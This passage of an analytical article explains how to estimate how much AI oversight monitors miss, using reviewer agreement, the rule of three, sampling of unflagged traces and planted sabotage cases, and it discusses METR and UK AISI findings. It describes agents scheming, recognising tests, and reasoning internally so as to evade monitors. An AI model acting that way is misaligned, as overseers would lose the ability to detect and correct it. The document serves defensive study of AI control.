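| | Second reviewer: true | Second reviewer: false |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: true | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer: false | 4 | 284 |

The reviewers agree on 290 of the 300 alarms, or 97%, but they would have agreed on about 93% even if they had picked their 12 and 10 "true" alarms at random, because both reject nearly everything. A more informative figure is that they agree on only 6 of the 16 alarms that at least one of them judged true. A developer that records only the final, agreed verdict loses this information.

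The same table gives a rough estimate of how many true alarms both reviewers missed. Suppose that further investigation confirms all 16. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first reviewer's 12, and so seems to catch about half of the true alarms. Since the second reviewer caught 10 in total, there should be about 20 true alarms, including about 4 that both reviewers missed.

This estimate assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but people tend to overlook the same things. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, one human audit earned an average of 21.9% of the credit for identifying planted flaws. Taking the better of two audits raised this to 33.9%, while unrelated misses would have raised it to about 39%. Even with three to six human audits of every sabotaged trace, 16 of the 33 flaws were not identified at all. So both reviewers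 probably missed more than 4. A second reviewer still helps, perhaps more than giving the first reviewer extra time. The auditors' AUROC rose only from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, which could be chance.

### The rule of three

Before a monitor goes into use, the developer can run it on innocent traces and count the false alarms. There may be none, which doesn't mean the false-positive rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent traces is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

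p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum number of samples needed to set a threshold.

None of the 49 audits of honest traces in the sabotage study reached a stated probability of 90%. Zero false alarms in 49 audits is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 6%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 49 audits covered only ten traces. If all the audits of a trace tended to go wrong together, there would in effect be only ten cases, and the upper limit would be about 26%. Similarly, when a developer runs one task 1,000 times, the uncertainty is larger than the number of runs suggests.

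| False-positive rate to rule out | Innocent traces needed, no false alarms | Innocent traces needed, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The developer has to choose the sample size beforehand. Someone who keeps adding traces until the result looks good will claim 95% confidence too often.

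Once a monitor is running on real traffic, the share of traces it flags gives an approximate upper limit on its false-positive rate, because nearly all traces are innocent. A monitor that flags 10,009 of 10 million traces has a false-positive rate of at most about 0.1%, and nobody has to read the traces to work this out.

### Reading what the monitor passed

Reviewers have no such shortcut for estimating misses. Suppose they read 30,000 random unflagged traces and find no scheming. By the rule of three, up to one in 10,000 unflagged traces could still contain scheming, which is 1,000 missed cases in 10 million. In the running example, the monitor caught 9 cases and missed 1, for a sensitivity of 90%. If it had missed 1,000, its sensitivity would have been under 1%. The sample is consistent with both, even though it took 500 hours to read at a minute per trace. To show that there were fewer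 than 10 misses, the reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million traces and find no scheming.

A developer can find more missed scheming by concentrating on traces that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the monitor has missed 100 scheming traces, and 80 of them are among the 100,000 unflagged traces with the highest scores. A random sample of 30,000 unflagged traces would include 0.3 of the 100 on average, and three times out of four it would include none. If reviewers instead read 20,000 of the high scorers and 10,000 of the rest, their sample would include 16 of the 100 on average.

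To estimate the total, the developer weights each find by the number of traces it represents. It reads one in five of the high-scoring traces, so 16 finds among them count as 80. It reads only about one in 990 of the rest, so a single find there would add 990 to the estimate. This makes the estimate erratic, but if the developer skipped the low-scoring traces, it could say nothing about them.

Concentrating the sample on higher-scoring traces makes reviewers more likely to find a missed case, but it gives a weaker guarantee if they find none. If they check 10,000 low-scoring traces and find no scheming, there could still be about 3,000 missed cases among all the low scorers, compared with 1,000 for the plain sample. The method also relies on the score carrying some information about the cases the monitor missed. If the monitor can't distinguish an agent's scheming from ordinary behavior,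 the traces will get low scores and reviewers will rarely check them. A developer can partly guard against this by also sampling heavily from traces with some other risk factor, such as the agent having access to passwords.

A sample also can't include traces that were never on the list. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. A random sample of the transcripts the agent found would not have exposed the mistake. It is safer to draw the sample from records the monitoring team doesn't control, such as bills for computing time, and then check that each run on the bill has a trace.

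### Reviewers' mistakes

So far the reviewers have recognised every scheming trace and never accused an innocent one. But when real cases are rare, even a small rate of false accusations greatly inflates the estimate of missed cases. If reviewers wrongly flag one in 1,000 innocent traces as scheming, they will report about 30 cases in a sample of 30,000. Scaled up to 10 million traces, that gives an estimate of 10,000 missed cases, even if there were none.

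In principle one can correct for this. Let r be the share of scheming traces that reviewers recognise and e the share of innocent ones that they wrongly accuse. The share of the sample that they report is then pr + (1 − p)e, where p is the true share, and so

p = (reported share − e) / (r − e).

Suppose the reported share is 0.1% and r is 80%. If e is also 0.1%, the estimate is zero. If e is 0.05%, the estimate is about 6,300 missed cases in 10 million. If e is 0.15%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible. To tell these values of e apart, the developer would have to test its reviewers on tens of thousands of traces known to be innocent, which it probably doesn't have.

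Treating the 30 reports as leads is more practical. Thirty traces are few enough for the reruns and checks that help distinguish scheming from innocent explanations, and these should rule out most of the false accusations. But they won't find scheming that the reviewers overlooked. If reviewers recognise only a share r of scheming traces, a clean sample of n traces puts the upper bound on the rate of missed scheming at about 3 / (r × n) instead of 3/n. If r is 10%, which is plausible for subtle sabotage, 30,000 clean traces are consistent with up to about 10,000 missed cases in 10 million.

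### Planting known cases

Since random reading can hardly ever measure sensitivity precisely, most of the evidence has to come from planted cases. A person can play the schemer, as in the sabotage study, or a developer can instruct a model to misbehave. METR (2026) used instructed models, giving agents an extra task to pursue alongside an ordinary one. Another model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be doing something besides the ordinary task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong its model was relative to the agent's. A developer therefore has to repeat the test whenever it upgrades its agents, even if it hasn't changed the monitor.

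Planted traces should go through every stage of review that a real one would. Suppose a developer plants 50. The monitor flags 45, an automated filter passes 20 of those to people, and the people recognise 15. The monitor catches 90% of the planted traces (with only 50 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%), but the company as a whole catches 30%. The filter drops 25 of the 35 missed traces, which a test of the monitor alone would not show. Testing the whole process matters a great deal for a company like Anthropic, whose staff read about one flag in 2,000.

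Planting test cases regularly can also reveal that a monitor has stopped working. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which affected its rating of chemical and biological risks. A test case sent through the live system every week might have exposed such a gap within a month, if it was the kind of case the gap let through.

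The planted agents must work on isolated copies of real systems, so that they do no damage if the monitor misses them. Somebody has to keep a list of the plants and remove them from the statistics, or they will inflate the count of alarms, as OpenAI's deliberate tests did. In the running example, 45 flagged plants would outnumber the true alarms by five to one, so reviewers might learn to recognise the plants and dismiss an alarm that didn't resemble one.

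### Do planted cases stand in for natural ones?

A monitor's catch rate on planted test cases depends on how researchers prepare them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports a study in which one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the preparation. Missing obvious planted cases is therefore good evidence that a monitor is weak, but catching them shows only that it catches cases of that kind.

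The developer can check whether its planted examples are too easy by comparing how often the monitor catches them with how often it catches misbehaviour found in some other way. OpenAI, for example, had a list of such misbehaviour in its employees' reports. If a monitor catches 95% of planted shortcuts but only 60% of the shortcuts that users complained about, the planted ones were too easy, and examples of scheming planted by the same people are probably too easy as well. This comparison works only for behaviour that users notice.

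Another check is to have a model that hasn't been told about the misconduct try to sort planted traces from ordinary ones. If it succeeds, for example because the planted projects have unusually tidy folders, the monitor may be relying on that tidiness too.

The agent may also suspect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the developer underestimates how often it misbehaves. Even a model instructed to scheme can spoil a planted case, for instance by remarking in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial. That remark gives the monitor a clue that a natural case might lack.

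METR raised the first of these problems in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were, because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that there might be more of the same kind. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to rely on that record for harms that people would notice, but much less so for covert preparation.

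### Monitors that lose their grip

Every bound given so far assumes that future traces will resemble those in the sample. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published evidence that this is a poor assumption. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), released on December 2, concerns "monitorability", or how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), draws on the institute's pre-release tests of new models. Many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

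According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an institute that tests AI models found that they write down their reasoning when a problem is hard, but that newer models can do more without writing it down. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. The report says the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

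These results come from tests, so they don't establish how often agents evade monitors in ordinary work. But they mean that a monitor's sensitivity measured on one model is a poor guide to its sensitivity on the next. A developer could run its planted cases twice with each new model, once with the written reasoning visible to the monitor and once without. If sensitivity falls sharply in the second run, the monitor depends on visible reasoning, which the institute expects to erode. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so there is no standard figure to compare the result with.

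### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lets outsiders judge the company's own argument that its models probably don't have a severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did. It calls harm from known or occasional misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive only "somewhat likely" to be. An appendix describes tests of the offline monitors, and one stated limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report.

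METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. During Anthropic's check, METR made minor changes in response to comments but changed none of its conclusions.

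METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

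METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's rating without endorsing its monitors. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, it will stop being low as they improve, whether or not the monitoring has changed. METR also wasn't confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk if there were one. It had only a document to work from, so it couldn't send planted cases through Anthropic's system or read a sample of unflagged traces. Those checks could have shown how much the monitors miss.

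More access doesn't always leave the public better informed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined a different question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR had much greater access for it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to take METR's word for how it weighed that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

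### What a developer should publish

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an earlier incident at OpenAI, thinks it is premature to verify companies' safety claims because the claims are too vague to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies and outside investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means and which evaluators do good work.

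The evidence needed to check a monitor fits on a page. The most basic part is a count of alarms by severity, with how many people reviewed and what the reviewers concluded. The numbers below are invented and continue the running example of 10,009 alarms.

| Severity | Alarms | Reviewed | Harmless | Mistake | Overeager | Possible scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 | 300, at random | 246 | 36 | 18 | 0 |
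| Moderate | 500 | 500 | 360 | 82 | 57 | 1 |
| High | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The 18 overeager cases among the 300 low alarms reviewed imply about 570 among all 9,500. The reviewers found no scheming in those 300, but the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 95 cases among all 9,500, which is a reason to read more of them. If the company had published only a total, such as "two possible cases in 809 reviewed alarms", readers couldn't make these estimates, because the reviewers read every serious alarm but few of the minor ones.

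The company should also publish how many cases it planted, who designed them, and how many survived each stage. It should give the number of unflagged traces that people read, how they chose them and what they found, along with the share of traffic that no monitor reads. The results from planted cases and unflagged traces are most useful together. If reviewers found nothing in 30,000 random unflagged traces but recognised only three-quarters of the planted cases that reached them, the upper bound on missed cases rises from 1,000 to about 1,300. It rises further if the cases that the monitor misses are also harder for people to recognise.

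Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of their tests. A description of the planted cases that the monitor missed would help anyone trying to evade it, including a future model that had read the description in training. But a catch rate and a count of reviewed alarms reveal very little. The company could publish these figures and show the cases to an outside evaluator who is free to say whether they were realistic.
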